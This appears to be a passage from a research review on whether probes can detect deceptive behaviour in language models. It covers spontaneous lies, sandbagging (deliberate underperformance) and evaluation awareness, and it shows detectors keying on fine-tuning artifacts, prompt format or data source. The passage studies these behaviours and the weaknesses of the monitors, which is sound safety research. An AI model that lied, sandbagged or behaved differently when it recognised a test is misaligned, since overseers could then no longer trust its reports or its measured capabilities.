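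In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between instructed and spontaneous lies. Their detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but performed at or near chance on lies the models told without instruction. The sample of spontaneous lies was small, and some of its labels look doubtful. In one published example, the answer labelled deceptive discloses the same damaging audit finding as the truthful answer, so no detector could be expected to separate the two reliably.

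### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A probe trained to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may instead detect the training that produced it. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a model to sandbag and trained a probe to distinguish it from the original model. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on a retrained version of the sandbagger. But it was detecting fine-tuning, because it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of examples from two models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way without teaching them to sandbag.

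The researchers then replaced the original model with a harmless fine-tuned one in the probe's training data. Within a single training run, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 and flagged at most 1.5% of harmless examples, but it did not generalize to other runs. The replacement broke the link between fine-tuning and the label, but details of the particular run apparently still correlated with the label.

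Choosing the comparison data was also difficult in an audit exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Deception probes correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms on harmless models with unrelated habits, such as using double negatives.

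Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, which also differ in format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for its probe, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. This rules out two simple explanations for the probe's performance, but other differences in format could still explain it.

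In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the effect of format directly by using a language model to rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
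| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

When format and label were completely correlated, the probe learned format almost exclusively. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic style without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe relied on layout rather than tone. Training on all four kinds of prompt removed the correlation and most of the errors.

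The improved probe may still not detect evaluation. All the user prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of conversations, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the source of the text still matched the label in every example. The conversational test prompts were only the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark, and these may contain little sign of a test. A probe that classifies all of them as evaluation could be recognising the dataset they came from.

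Matched pairs avoid differences in source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts written to match in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as ordinary use and the other presents it as a test. Wording that suggests a test still accompanies the test label in every pair, so a probe built from these pairs might respond to a user who mentions a benchmark in an ordinary request.
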